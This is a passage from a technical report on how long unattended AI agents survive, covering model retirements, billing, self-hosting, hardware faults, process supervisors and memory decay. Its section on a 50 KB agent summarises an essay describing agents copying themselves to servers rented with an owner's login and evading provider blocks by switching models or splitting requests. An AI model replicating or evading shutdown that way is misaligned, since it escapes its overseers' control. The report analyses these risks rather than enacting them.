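| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 142 | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 56 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 63 | 14 days |

Most of these models lasted between 12 and 18 months, but three recent Gemini models lasted less than five. Published policies are only a rough guide to how much notice an agent will get. OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its published minimum is six months for generally available models. Google wrote on September 18, 2026 that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on November 2 and stopped serving it on December 1.

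When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it return an error. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation service Make, warned customers that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Some agents in AI Village, a long-running public experiment, ended permanently when their models were withdrawn. Usually an agent only needs a new model name in its settings, but the new model may not accept the same requests. For example, newer Claude models reject any request that changes the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, so an agent that updates the name but still sends its old temperature will get another error.

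Google avoids the sudden stop by routing requests for the old name to a newer model. An agent that requests Gemini 3.7 Flash now gets Gemini 3.8 Flash, and may never detect the change. The agent keeps its notes, though the new model may use them differently. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to a different kind of model, from the faster Flash line. That model no longer accepts several of the old settings, so some requests may still fail.

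An agent can easily prepare for its model's retirement while the model still works. OpenAI's list of available models includes machine-readable shutdown dates, so a daily script can warn the agent months ahead. The agent can then test a replacement, compare its answers with the old model's, and switch to it. After the shutdown, the agent has no working model, so something else has to make the switch. OpenAI and Anthropic also email customers about retirements, but this helps an unattended agent only if it can read its owner's email.

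According to the lifetime formulas, missing a model switch can cut an agent's average lifetime roughly in half. With a breakdown every 30 days and 95% repair coverage, an agent lasts 590 days on average. The mean falls to about 300 days if the agent starts on the day its model is released, the model lasts as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and nobody ever changes the model setting.

### Suspension, bills and identity

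A provider can suspend an account because it suspects misuse or because a bill is unpaid. An agent can handle a model's retirement by switching to another model name, but a suspended account usually can't use any model. A suspension also has no shutdown date that a script could read in advance. Restoring access may require an appeal, usually from the account holder. The agent can keep working only if it already has an account with another provider.

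Billing can stop an agent even when its card is valid. In March 2026 Google introduced prepaid plans and spending caps. A cap protects an owner from an agent that wastes money in a loop, but a cap or an empty prepaid balance can also stop an agent that is working properly. Price increases make this more likely. Gemini 4 Carbon's introductory rate ended on November 30, and its price doubled to $4 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $20 per million output tokens. An agent that usually spent just under its monthly cap would now reach it halfway through the month. Google also warns that Carbon can use more tokens than Argon on complex tasks, so requests that Google reroutes from Argon to Carbon may cost more even at the same rate.

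Identity rules limit which models an agent can switch to. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI offers its Daybreak cybersecurity service to approved defenders in two tiers. When it retires an older security model in February 2027, the recommended replacement will be whichever cyber model the customer has permission to use. An agent can't tell from the retirement table alone whether it will have a replacement.

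Access can also depend on an account's history. In September 2026 Google limited Gemini 2.5 to customers who had already used it. If an agent had then copied itself and opened a new account for the copy, the copy could not have called Gemini 2.5, even though the original still could.

### A 50 KB agent that can change models

In the March 2026 essay that put an OpenClaw agent's distinctive files at about 50 KB, the author calls an agent that spreads by copying those files a personality self-replicator, and contrasts it with a model that steals its own weights. Weights take up a terabyte or more, and some companies guard against their theft, while the text files would upload in a fraction of a second even over a slow home connection. An agent with its owner's login for a hosting company could rent a server overnight, install OpenClaw, copy the files and start a second instance. The author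 thinks current models are well able to do all of this.

In exchange, the copy depends on a host, a source of money and, above all, a company that answers its model requests. The author says people could shut it down through any of these. Hosts could look for servers that call model providers unusually often, payment companies could tighten identity checks, and model providers could learn to recognise and refuse such agents.

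The author says that an agent blocked by a model provider can switch to another model, or break its work into requests that look harmless individually. In March the author thought that only the most advanced models could run a long-lived agent, which left few alternatives, but expected more models, including open ones, to become suitable, and this has largely happened. Switching is also technically simple, because many providers accept requests in the same format. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried a new Chinese model using a general command that needed only a web address, a key and the model's name.

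Getting the key is the hard part for an agent acting alone, because once its only provider has blocked it, the agent can't reason about how to open an account with another. Switching therefore works for agents that prepared for it, and for a population spread over several providers, where copies on other providers keep running. It would not help if providers shared information and blocked the same agents. The author concludes that stopping such agents could range from simple to very difficult, and that the hardest case is an agent that uses an open model on a decentralised network, where no single host can shut it down.

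### What a self-hosted model needs

An agent that runs on a self-hosted open model doesn't need a model provider, but it is harder to move. The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 TB. Uploading them over a slow home connection, at 10 megabits per second, would take 13 days, compared with 0.04 seconds for 50 KB of text.

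They also need a large machine. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators has 1.5 TB of accelerator memory, so the compressed weights just fit, with about 0.1 TB left for the text the model is working on. At eight bits per parameter, the model needs two such servers and stops if either one does. The free hosting plans that could run a 50 KB agent don't offer comparable hardware.

A driver lets the operating system use the accelerators. The inference server, which loads the weights and answers requests, runs on top of the driver, and both have to match the hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean project that trained a model on B200s soon after they came out. Some programs would not compile because Triton, a tool that translates code for GPUs, did not yet support the version of Nvidia's software that the new chips needed. An agent that has pinned a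 working set of software versions can keep using them until the machine fails. If the only replacement available has a newer type of accelerator, the pinned versions may not run on it.

Electricity and rent are the remaining costs. An eight-B200 server can draw more than 10 kW, far more than a household socket supplies, so most owners would rent one in a data centre. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per accelerator, the server costs about $17,500 a month, even when the agent is idle. At the $10 per million output tokens that Willison reports for Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same money buys 1.75 billion tokens, or more than 600 per second all month. A single agent would rarely write that much. Sharing the server among many agents makes it affordable, but they all stop if it breaks.

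### How often accelerator servers fail

The best-known failure record, published in 2024, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. Lablup recounts that the training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is up to 2,048 servers, or about one interruption for every 264 days that a server ran.

The rates in newer records differ by a factor of two. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, or one per 435 server-days. Lablup recorded 17 failures on 63 B200 servers over 55 days in 2025, or one per 204 server-days. Lablup's rate could easily be off by half because it is based on so few failures.

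These figures are imperfect estimates for one server running one agent. In a training job, thousands of machines work in lockstep, so a loose network cable between two of them counts as an interruption. Communication timeouts and network equipment caused 14% of the interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' list, and a single server would avoid some of them. Training also works accelerators harder than answering one agent's requests does. On the other hand, these companies had staff who monitored the machines and removed the faulty ones.

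Individual machines also vary widely around the average. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, sometimes because it had slowed down without reporting an error. The owner of a single server will probably see few problems, but has perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of getting a server that constantly causes trouble.

Software can deal with many of the faults. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures had error codes for which the standard response is to restart the program, reset the accelerator or reboot the server, and a script outside the inference server can do all three. But a person has to replace a worn-out part. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many repairs are left to the vendor. An outside company's servicing schedule was the main limit on repair time for the roughly 2,000 accelerators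 described in *SIGMA* (2025). Instead of waiting for a repair, an agent in a rented data centre can ask for another machine and load its weights there, if it has kept a copy elsewhere.

Silent data corruption, in which an accelerator returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, is the most awkward fault for a self-hosted agent because the agent would have to investigate it using the damaged model. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers. Some came from silent corruption and others from calculations that failed visibly. Finding each cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta's engineers looked for bad machines by running the same calculation on many servers and comparing the results. An agent with one server could store the exact answers to a few fixed questions,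 repeat the questions every day with all randomness turned off, and use a simple script to compare the new answers with the stored ones.

### How far open weights lag behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. The figures exclude unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar average gap for early 2026, about four months.

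The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that in October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

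The lag affects an agent's upkeep mainly through repair coverage. The table assumes that the best rented models have a 40-hour time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, that open models follow the same path later, and that something needing a one-hour repair breaks every 30 days. The shape parameter $\kappa$ is 0.7, as before. The last row uses Epoch AI's 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year.

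| Model | Lag | Implied horizon | Repairs completed | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rented model | None | 40 hours | 95% | 590 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | 22 hours | 92% | 400 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 6 months | 13 hours | 89% | 270 days |
| Small model on a consumer GPU | 12 months | 4 hours | 77% | 130 days |

A three-month lag shortens the agent's lifetime by about a third on these assumptions, which leave out hardware faults. If the server also fails every 435 days and nothing repairs it, the agent with Kimi lasts about 210 days instead of 400. If a script fixes nine out of ten of those failures, the agent lasts about 360 days.

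The comparison favours open weights more when the rented model is old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 14 months old when it was shut down, so an agent that had waited until then to switch was using a model much further behind the frontier than a newly released open one. But an agent that keeps the same open weights for years also falls behind, and no shutdown date forces it to look for something better. The old model does its old jobs as well as before, but the libraries it has to repair change in ways its training didn't cover.

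For an agent that has to defend its own server, slow patching is probably a greater risk than a model that lags in cybersecurity, since attackers don't need the best models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Which failures each choice removes

Renting an open model from an outside host lies between the two. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Anyone with enough accelerators could offer the same model once the weights were public.

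| Failure | Closed model through an API | Open weights from an outside host | Open weights on the agent's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model retired | Typically after 12 to 18 months | One host may drop it, but others can offer it | Does not happen |
| Model replaced without the agent's knowledge | Possible | Possible | Does not happen |
| Model account suspended or key expired | Stops the agent | Stops it until it reaches another host | Does not happen, but a rented server has its own account |
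| Payment fails | Model requests stop | Model requests stop | The server goes, and the model with it |
| Accelerator or driver fails | The provider repairs it | The host repairs it | A script, the agent or a person has to repair it |
| Provider ends support for old encryption | Stops an outdated agent | Stops an outdated agent | Does not affect the model |

Self-hosting therefore protects an agent from failures caused by a company's decisions but exposes it to hardware failures. This suits an agent that someone is trying to block, if it has the money. Renting is usually better for an agent whose only problem is that nobody maintains it, because a script can change a model's name but can't replace a failed accelerator.

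An agent can also rent a frontier model for daily work and keep a small open model on a desktop computer for emergencies. If the rented model stops responding, the small model only has to read the error and switch to another provider, which is much easier than the one-hour repairs in the table. The small model could not reopen a suspended account or replace an expired card, so someone has to open and fund an account with the other provider beforehand.

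## Automatic recovery without intelligence, from Erlang to Kubernetes

A script can restart a crashed inference server without diagnosing the crash. Telephone and internet companies have relied on this kind of repair for decades, and much of the software they use for it is free. Such repairs fix some kinds of fault almost every time but never fix others.

### Erlang's supervision trees

Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang for telephone systems that have to run continuously. An Erlang program consists of many small processes, sometimes hundreds of thousands on one machine. Each has its own memory and communicates with the others only by sending messages, so a crash in one can't corrupt another's data.

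Some of these processes are supervisors, which start other processes, monitor them and restart them when they die. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* describes three main restart strategies. Suppose an agent's supervisor starts a memory store, then a model connection, then a mailbox reader, and the connection crashes. Under "one for one", the supervisor restarts only the connection. Under "one for all", it restarts all three. Under "rest for one", it restarts the connection and the mailbox reader, which started later and may depend on it, but not the memory store.

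A restart is useless if the new process immediately hits the same fault, so each supervisor limits how often it restarts processes. The default is one restart in five seconds. If the process crashes again within that time, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself. The supervisor one level up either restarts that whole branch or stops too. Each escalation restarts a larger part of the program, which can clear a fault that several processes share. If the top supervisor stops, the program ends, and something outside it has to start it again.

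These limits are easy to set badly. If two levels of supervisors each allow ten restarts, a broken process gets 100 attempts. A supervisor that allows ten restarts per second may never reach its limit, and the process then keeps crashing "until someone intervenes manually". For systems that nobody monitors, the documentation suggests allowing at most about one restart a minute before escalating.

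### Software designed to crash

Restarts work because many crashes come from rare combinations of events that probably won't recur straight away. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed building internet services around this fact. The only way to stop one of their programs is to crash it, and every start runs the recovery code. That code therefore gets regular use, whereas most programs run theirs only in emergencies, when an untested mistake does the most harm. The mechanism that stops a program has to be outside it, because a frozen program may not be able to shut itself down.

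A program can crash safely only if it keeps nothing important in its own memory. Candea and Fox put lasting data in separate stores and label each request to show whether it is safe to repeat. An agent also needs to know which of its actions are safe to repeat. It can read an email twice without harm, but if it crashes after paying an invoice and before recording the payment, it may pay again.

Crash-only design also gives every resource a lease that expires unless the holder renews it. For example, a free email provider may delete a user's data after six months without a login. Leases let a service clean up after dead programs, but they give an unattended agent more deadlines to meet.

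Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), makes the case for fast repair with the standard formula for availability, the share of time a system is working:

$$A = \frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

Availability is MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair. An agent that breaks every 30 days and takes a day to repair is available 97% of the time. Cutting the repair time to a minute raises that to 99.998%, which is about what you'd get by making breakdowns 1,440 times rarer. But the formula assumes that every repair eventually succeeds. If one breakdown in ten can't be repaired, the agent stops for good after an average of 300 days, however fast the other repairs are.

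Fox also reports that, in surveys of telephone networks and large internet services, operators' mistakes caused more than half of the outages. The project responded with an undo function for system administrators, which it was adding to a mail server. An unattended agent that changes its own settings can make similar mistakes, so it needs an undo function too.

In 2001 IBM started a broader programme called autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and digestion without conscious effort. It aimed for systems that would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves. In IBM's design, administrators still set the goals, while software repeatedly monitors the system, analyses the data, plans a change and carries it out.

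### The Kubernetes control loop

Kubernetes, which Google open-sourced in 2014, applies a simpler loop to a cluster, a group of machines that share work. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares the loop to a thermostat. A person writes down the desired state, such as one running copy of an agent with certain settings and credentials. A program called a controller compares this with the cluster's current state and acts to remove any difference.

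A process can also freeze without exiting, so Kubernetes lets owners define health probes, small tests that it repeats at intervals. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, repeated failures of a liveness probe lead to a restart. If a readiness probe fails, Kubernetes stops sending requests to that copy but leaves it running.

The strengths and limits of this design are easiest to see by comparing how four different faults affect the same agent. Suppose the agent runs on a cluster of three machines and keeps its memory on a network disk.

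Kubernetes restarts a crashed process immediately. If the process crashes again, Kubernetes waits 10 seconds before restarting it, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes. The delay resets once the process has run normally for ten minutes. If a memory leak or a rare bug caused the crash, the first restart is usually enough to get the process working again.

Kubernetes detects a dead machine by the absence of heartbeats, the signals each machine sends regularly. By default, version 1.34 marks a machine's status as unknown after 50 seconds without a heartbeat. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, the controller then waits five minutes before it starts removing the programs assigned to that machine. Another controller creates a replacement copy of the agent on a healthy machine, and Kubernetes can attach the network disk there. The agent is down for at least six minutes, but it keeps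 its notes because they are on the network disk. A temporary disk would have disappeared with the old copy.

When an agent's token expires, a service starts rejecting its requests, and the result depends on how the agent's software handles the error. If the software exits, Kubernetes starts a new copy with the same expired token, which exits too. Once the delay between restarts reaches its five-minute maximum, this can continue indefinitely at up to 288 restarts a day. If the software instead logs the error and keeps running, the process looks healthy and Kubernetes does nothing. A probe could test the token, but a restart would still not renew it.

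If the provider of an external API renames a field in its replies, the agent's code can no longer read them. Every new copy contains the same code, so the agent again either restarts endlessly or runs without doing its job. Going back to an earlier version doesn't help, because that version expects the old name too.

In the first two cases, the desired state is correct but the cluster no longer matches it. In the other two, the desired state has become wrong because it includes an expired token or code written for an API that no longer exists. People wrote that desired state, and the controller has no procedure for revising it. According to Kubernetes' own description of its self-healing features, application errors "must be addressed separately".

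Anyone can move this boundary by writing another controller. An ACME client already works much like one, renewing website certificates, and a controller could renew some tokens in the same way if renewal doesn't need a person. But somebody has to anticipate the fault and write the repair, which is much harder for an API that could change in thousands of ways.

If the four faults were equally common and Kubernetes always repaired the first two, repair coverage would be 50%. An agent that breaks down every 30 days would then last 60 days on average. Adding a controller that always renewed the token would raise that to 120 days.

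### Recovery that makes an outage worse

Retries and restarts can also prolong an outage. Suppose a model server can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 70. Each client waits ten seconds for an answer, then resends the request, up to three times. During a short outage, requests pile up until every new one has to wait more than ten seconds. The clients give up and resend, which raises the load to 280 requests a second. Once the server is running again, it spends its time answering requests that clients have already given up on.

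Engineers call this a metastable failure. A temporary problem pushes the system into a bad state, and the system's own reactions keep it there after the problem is gone. In this example, restarting the server clears the queue, but the queue is too long again after about six seconds. To end the outage, someone has to cut new requests below 25 a second or stop the clients from resending.

Candea and Fox warned in 2003 that repeated requests can overload a component that is still recovering. In their design, the component sends its callers a wait time. Kubernetes reduces the same risk by increasing the delay between successive restarts.

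Kubernetes also limits how fast it moves work off machines that seem to have failed. It normally clears at most one machine every ten seconds. If at least 55% of the machines in a zone seem unhealthy at once, it slows to one every 100 seconds, or stops entirely in clusters of up to 50 machines. If every machine in the cluster seems dead, the controller moves nothing because it assumes its own network connection has failed. These limits can prevent recovery in small clusters. If two of the three machines in the earlier example really do fail together, the agent may stay down even though the third has room for it.

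For an agent, a restart loop can also be expensive. Suppose it reads 50,000 tokens of notes at each start, then crashes when it reaches the changed API. At $4 per million input tokens, 288 restarts a day cost about $58. The loop could use up a monthly budget within days without fixing the API problem.

### The upkeep of Kubernetes itself

Kubernetes needs maintenance too. According to its *Patch Releases* page, each version gets about 14 months of support, with only essential fixes in the last two. Patches usually come out monthly. Itechtics' *Kubernetes End of Life* lists October 27, 2026 as the end of support for version 1.34, and October 28, 2027 for 1.37, the newest of the three versions still supported. A cluster installed today and never upgraded will therefore keep running after October 2027, but without security fixes.

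A more serious problem may follow shortly afterwards, when the cluster's internal certificates expire. Kubernetes' *Certificate Management with kubeadm* explains that kubeadm, a standard installation tool, creates certificates that last one year by default, though the owner can choose a longer period when installing the cluster. Upgrading the cluster's central software renews them. Otherwise, a person or script has to run a renewal command on every machine that hosts this software and then restart its components.

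*Kubernetes certificate expiry*, a troubleshooting guide, describes how a cluster's central server can go into a restart loop if nobody renews its certificates, because each new copy loads the same expired ones. This is the same kind of fault that Kubernetes can't repair in an agent. Programs that are already running usually continue, and each machine can still restart its own crashed processes, but nothing moves the agent to another machine if its own fails.

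Managed services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft renew these certificates for their customers. Switch, a Swiss provider, also forces an upgrade when a cluster's version reaches its end date (*Supported Kubernetes Versions*). This protects a neglected agent from running on outdated software, but the new version may no longer accept the agent's old configuration. The owner also has to keep paying the provider. For a single small agent, an ordinary server with a supervisor and good backups is probably easier to maintain than a cluster.

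### Hive: one week with Linux in charge

*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes moving a group of coding agents onto this older machinery. Anderson, a researcher at IBM, was using the agents to build and maintain a dashboard for Kubernetes. At first they relied on scheduling features in their own harnesses. Sessions stopped at permission prompts, loops ended silently, and usage limits killed sessions, which nothing restarted. Anderson would wake to find every agent had been idle for hours.

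The lesson was "Never trust the agent to keep itself alive." Anderson's replacement system, Hive, leaves scheduling and restarts to standard Linux tools. Systemd keeps the agents' processes running, and cron starts jobs at set times. Hive checks for crashed processes every ten seconds. Every 20 minutes, a shell script checks whether each agent has recently updated its heartbeat file, and kills and restarts any agent that hasn't. Another timer restarts all sessions every six days, because one harness's built-in schedule expires after seven days.

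Hive stops retrying after a set number of failed restarts and alerts a person. After three failed attempts to fix a bug, it marks the bug as skipped and notifies Anderson. A separate database records who is working on what, so a restarted agent can pick up an unfinished task. Candea and Fox recommended something similar for web services 23 years earlier.

Anderson reported the results after only about a week of full autonomy. In that time the agents closed at least 36 issues and merged at least 20 changes, and none of their fixes caused an incident in production. A week is long enough to see whether agents still stop overnight, but the six-day restart had time to run only about once, and few credentials or software versions would have expired. Anderson was also still available to answer alerts, so the week did not test whether the agents could run unattended.

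### Springdrift: an agent on Erlang's platform

In *Springdrift*, Brady (2026) reports on a longer run with one agent and one operator. Springdrift uses Erlang's supervisors and runs the main loop, the mailbox reader, the scheduler and each specialist sub-agent as separate processes, so a stuck request to the model doesn't stop the rest of the program. The agent operated on 19 days over a 23-day period. The supervision system handled 714 model timeouts, about 38 per operating day, and several sub-agent crashes without manual intervention.

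Restarts did not fix Springdrift's design faults, but the agent helped find some of them. On March 15, it found that detailed records of the previous day's work were missing, although summaries had survived. It compared the two and wrote a bug report suggesting that the software kept the detailed records only in temporary memory and lost them when it restarted. The report led to a fix. Two weeks later, the agent traced another gap in its records to a step that never finished. Brady chose these cases as illustrations and did not check how often the agent's diagnoses were right.

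Process supervision can miss a process that keeps running but works incorrectly. On April 5, a bug in Springdrift's safety filter made it reject every reply, including one-word acknowledgements, so the agent could do its work but not deliver it. A supervisor that only restarts dead processes would not have restarted the filter, because it was still running. A separate monitor detected the problem because it counted rejected replies and failed tools instead of checking whether processes were alive.

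### Supervisors for known faults, models for new ones

Both systems suggest the same division of labour. A supervisor tries a restart first, because that takes seconds and uses few resources. If restarts keep failing, it stops retrying and passes the logs to a model. Unlike a Kubernetes controller, the model can change the desired state, for example by rewriting the code for a new API. If that fails too, the supervisor alerts a person, if there is one.

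The two kinds of repair complement each other because they cover different faults. In the earlier example of four equally common faults, a model would fix 95% of the expired tokens and changed APIs if it matched the success rate calculated for one-hour repairs.

| Who repairs | Repair coverage | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 30 days |
| The model alone | 47.5% | 57 days |
| The supervisor alone | 50% | 60 days |
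| Both | 97.5% | 1,200 days |

The model alone does badly because it can't restart its own dead process. The 95% figure is optimistic for tokens that only a person can renew, and how well models diagnose unfamiliar faults needs to be tested. But even if the model fixed only half of the token and API failures, the supervisor and model together would last 120 days, twice as long as the supervisor alone.

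A model that can change the desired state can also damage it. The supervisor should therefore keep the last working version, test each new one with a health probe, and restore the old one if the test fails. The agent should not be able to edit the supervisor's files, because one bad edit could disable both restarts and rollback.

This arrangement still doesn't cover an expired key to the model. If that happens once in 300 days and nothing repairs it, the mean lifetime in the last row of the table falls from 1,200 days to 240. A simple supervisor rule that switches to a second, already funded provider would restore most of the lost time.

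## How an agent's memory degrades over months

When a supervisor restarts an agent or a second provider supplies its model, the agent carries on from whatever its memory contains. After a few months, its full history is too long for a model to read at every step, so the agent works from a reduced version.

Harnesses reduce the history in three ways. The model can add, edit and delete notes as it works. The harness can compact the history into a summary, or it can store the old text and search it for a few passages that match the current question. Many agents combine these methods. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long runs, because harnesses often trigger it well before the model's input is full.

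A model that writes a note or summary has to choose what to keep before it's clear what will be needed. A summary written while the agent is repairing a website may leave out the name of the domain registrar, which nobody needs until the renewal ten months later. The next summary is written from this one, so it can't restore the name. A detail with a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 of them. Staying below Eigen's error threshold doesn't protect a single agent from this, because the threshold assumes selection among many copies. Searching the original text avoids the loss, but finding the right passage gets harder as similar ones accumulate.

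### AgingBench

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built the AgingBench benchmark to measure how an agent's recall changes as its history grows. They did over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions, using six scenarios (including a research assistant, a household planner and a programmer's helper), ten memory systems and six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models were mostly cheap, such as GPT-4o mini, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

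A program generates each history by planting facts in ordinary conversations. In the main runs, which have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens, the user states every test fact in the first eight sessions. Later sessions add distractions: the user might give their own library card number once, then later mention an uncle's and a cousin's. At ten points between session 8 and session 50, the agent answers a fixed set of questions, and a program compares its replies with an answer key.

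The benchmark separates four mechanisms:

- Compression aging is loss through writing and rewriting. The score is the share of test facts missing from memory at the end.
- Interference aging happens when similar entries crowd out a fact that is still in memory. The score is the fall in accuracy on such facts.
- Revision aging happens when a value changes and the agent keeps giving an old one. The score is the share of changed values for which it does so.
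- Maintenance aging is loss caused by an operation on the agent itself, such as a change of model. The score is the extra share of stored facts that disappear, compared with an identical run without the operation.

The table gives the losses, in percentage points, for seven of the ten systems with GPT-6 Luna. For the last column, GPT-4o mini took over the memory at session 30.

| Memory system | Method | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
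|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Searches the raw conversation | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | Searches pages, topic summaries and a user profile | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| Mem0 | Searches facts that a model extracted | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| SimpleMem | Searches extracted facts, and plans each search | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Self-managed | Keeps a notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summarize | Rewrites one summary after every session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
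| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

Systems that keep everything rarely lose a fact, but most of them often return an outdated one. The two summarising systems keep up with changes better, but they lose facts that never changed. Their summaries had to fit into about 2% of the original text's length, so they would probably lose fewer facts with a looser limit.

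As Zhu and colleagues conclude, no system does best on all four measures, but some combinations of model and memory system hardly degraded. A notebook maintained by Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 1, 3, 4 and 0 points on the four measures, whereas GPT-4o mini lost 76% of the facts in its notebook. A better model helps much less when it only reads stored passages. Naive RAG's interference loss was 37 points with both GPT-4o mini and GPT-6 Luna, because the search index determines which passages the model sees.

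In two benchmark runs, the agent lost the name of the user's favourite cosmetics brand, which the user had mentioned only once, early on. In the first run, GPT-6 Luna's summary kept the brand for 30 sessions, but the line containing it moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. The summary then exceeded its word limit, and the harness cut off the end, including the brand. OpenClaw's harness also cuts off long instruction files, so this can happen outside a benchmark. In the second run, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. When asked about the brand at the end of the run, it named one that the user's old roommate likes.

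Agents have even more trouble with values they must work out from many updates. When a value had changed 30 times and the whole conversation was still in context, GPT-6 Luna correctly gave the current value 83% of the time, the previous value 64% of the time, and the number of changes 6% of the time. An agent that is allowed to retry a payment three times should therefore keep the count in a database, not in its notes.

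### Locating the fault

A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the agent failed to store the fact, failed to find it or misread it. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. First the agent works normally, with accuracy $A_1$. Then a program replaces its search with a perfect one, which hands over every stored item that contains the right answer or a competing one, without marking which is which. This gives accuracy $A_2$. Finally the program also replaces the agent's writing, by handing over the original passages from the conversation, which gives $A_3$. The error then splits into three parts:

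$$1 - A_1 = \underbrace{(A_2 - A_1)}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{(A_3 - A_2)}_{\text{writing}} + \underbrace{(1 - A_3)}_{\text{use}}$$

In one test, the user's budget app works with ZephyrBank and a friend's app works with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's app, six of seven memory systems wrongly answered StarlingBank. Perfect search corrected three of them. The other three needed the original passages because their stores no longer connected ZephyrBank to the user's app. Mem0's store, for example, contained the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" but no record of what "It" referred to, so better search would not have helped.

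GPT-6 Luna answered wrongly at most 3% of the time when given only the original passages, so its ability to use them was rarely the problem. The error rate rose when the same passages were mixed with the rest of the agent's context, reaching 20% for Mem0 by session 50.

### When another model takes over the notes

Most rented models are available for 12 to 18 months, so an agent that runs for years will have to switch models and keep its memory. In AgingBench, switching models hardly affected systems that search stored text or facts, but it could greatly affect memories that the model rewrites. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-6 Luna with the same notebook raised the share of stored facts that survived by 21 percentage points, compared with continuing to use GPT-4o mini. The opposite switch lowered the share by 18 points.

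Switching to a newer model can also make an agent lose more of its memory. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over the Consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, the loss of stored facts rose by 64 percentage points. Haiku 5.5 also loses far more than Haiku 4.5 when it runs that system from the start (88% against 30%), so it seems to have handled the older model's notes the way it handles its own. These effects vary widely between histories; the 24-point loss in the table's Summarize row, for example, has a standard deviation of 50 points. An agent should therefore save its memory before changing models and try the new model on a copy first.

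The experiment changed only the model that writes the memory. When a model is retired in practice, the model that reads the memory usually changes too, and Shen (2026) argues in *Neither Layer Alone* that a new model can misread records that nobody has altered. Suppose the agent's memory contains a note to email a vendor after confirming approval. The approval may be current, or someone may have withdrawn it since. If the note doesn't include its source, date or conditions, the two cases look identical, and no model can act correctly in both. Shen proposes storing that information with every memory. The argument is logically sound, but Shen reports no experiments on how often new models misread old notes.

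### Two months of logs from a real project

AgingBench's histories are synthetic, while *Memory as Infrastructure* is Helwig's record of a real project. From January to August 2026, Helwig developed a simulation program of about 633,000 lines almost entirely through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent's memory software uses hooks, small programs that the harness starts at fixed moments, such as the beginning of a session. From July 2 to August 30, the software logged every hook run, and 85 of the 78,933 runs failed. All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks, and none came in the last 20 days.

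| Fault | When in 2026 | Failures | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows rejected characters in the transcripts | July 2 | 20 | One text encoding everywhere |
| Search-index fault and locked database | July 2–6 | 34 | A limit on search queries |
| Errors while saving session records | July 7–20 | 17 | A fix for 13; the other four stopped for no known reason |
| Control characters broke the text search | July to August 10 | 14 | Cleaning the text first |

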